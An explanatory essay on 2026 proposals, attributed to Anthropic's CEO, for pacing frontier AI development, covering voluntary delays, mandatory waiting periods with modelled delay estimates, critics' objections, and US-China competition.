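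*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) calls for slower progress and warns that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. Amodei also thinks competition can reward caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

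This "Race to the Top" changes what competition rewards, without any new law. But it works only for practices that recruits or customers notice and care about. Amodei admits that it works best for the leading company, which also speeds up the field by being ahead. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices.

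Amodei says Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He calls the delay very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The delay applies only to Anthropic and leaves its rivals' incentives unchanged. It may not even slow Anthropic much. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. If it is roughly right, the delay adds little safety, but Anthropic also loses little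 of its position in the race to automate research.

Amodei's main proposal for a speed limit is a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve future ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait voluntarily. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effects with the AI Futures Project's model, as did the group itself:

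| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

These figures assume that companies wait after each new model. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If a new model would make research 10% faster, a company that waits 60 days for it loses about six days' work. Amodei had hoped to gain an extra year or two. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the plan to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometers per hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop.

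A waiting period for every US company would give people more time without penalizing the cautious companies. But slowing all competitors equally doesn't change which of them grows fastest, so selection would still favor the same companies. Amodei's other proposals could change what selection favors. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, and government power to block models that pose an unacceptable risk. If a company couldn't use or sell a dangerous model, it would gain much less by building one.

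Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that regulation can reward some uses of technology and punish others, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Amodei's company is winning the race, so a limit that slowed everyone equally would help it stay ahead. No law sets such a limit yet, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that US legislation has largely stalled, though this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January.

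Even a strict US law would leave in place the competition between countries that Bostrom worried about. Amodei rejects a complete pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, and he says US models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland thinks making AI safe will take many years of slower progress, so the United States probably needs an agreement with China.

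A US slowdown might reduce that lead by less than Bostrom's argument suggests. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, point out that it would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker US models to learn from or steal. Suppose the US lead is nine months and US companies halve their pace. If Chinese companies made all their progress independently, they would catch up in 18 months. If half their progress came from copying US models, they would slow to three quarters of their old pace and need three years.

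The two governments have begun to talk, and in September the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline may help each side learn what the other is doing, but it doesn't reduce what either could gain by racing ahead.
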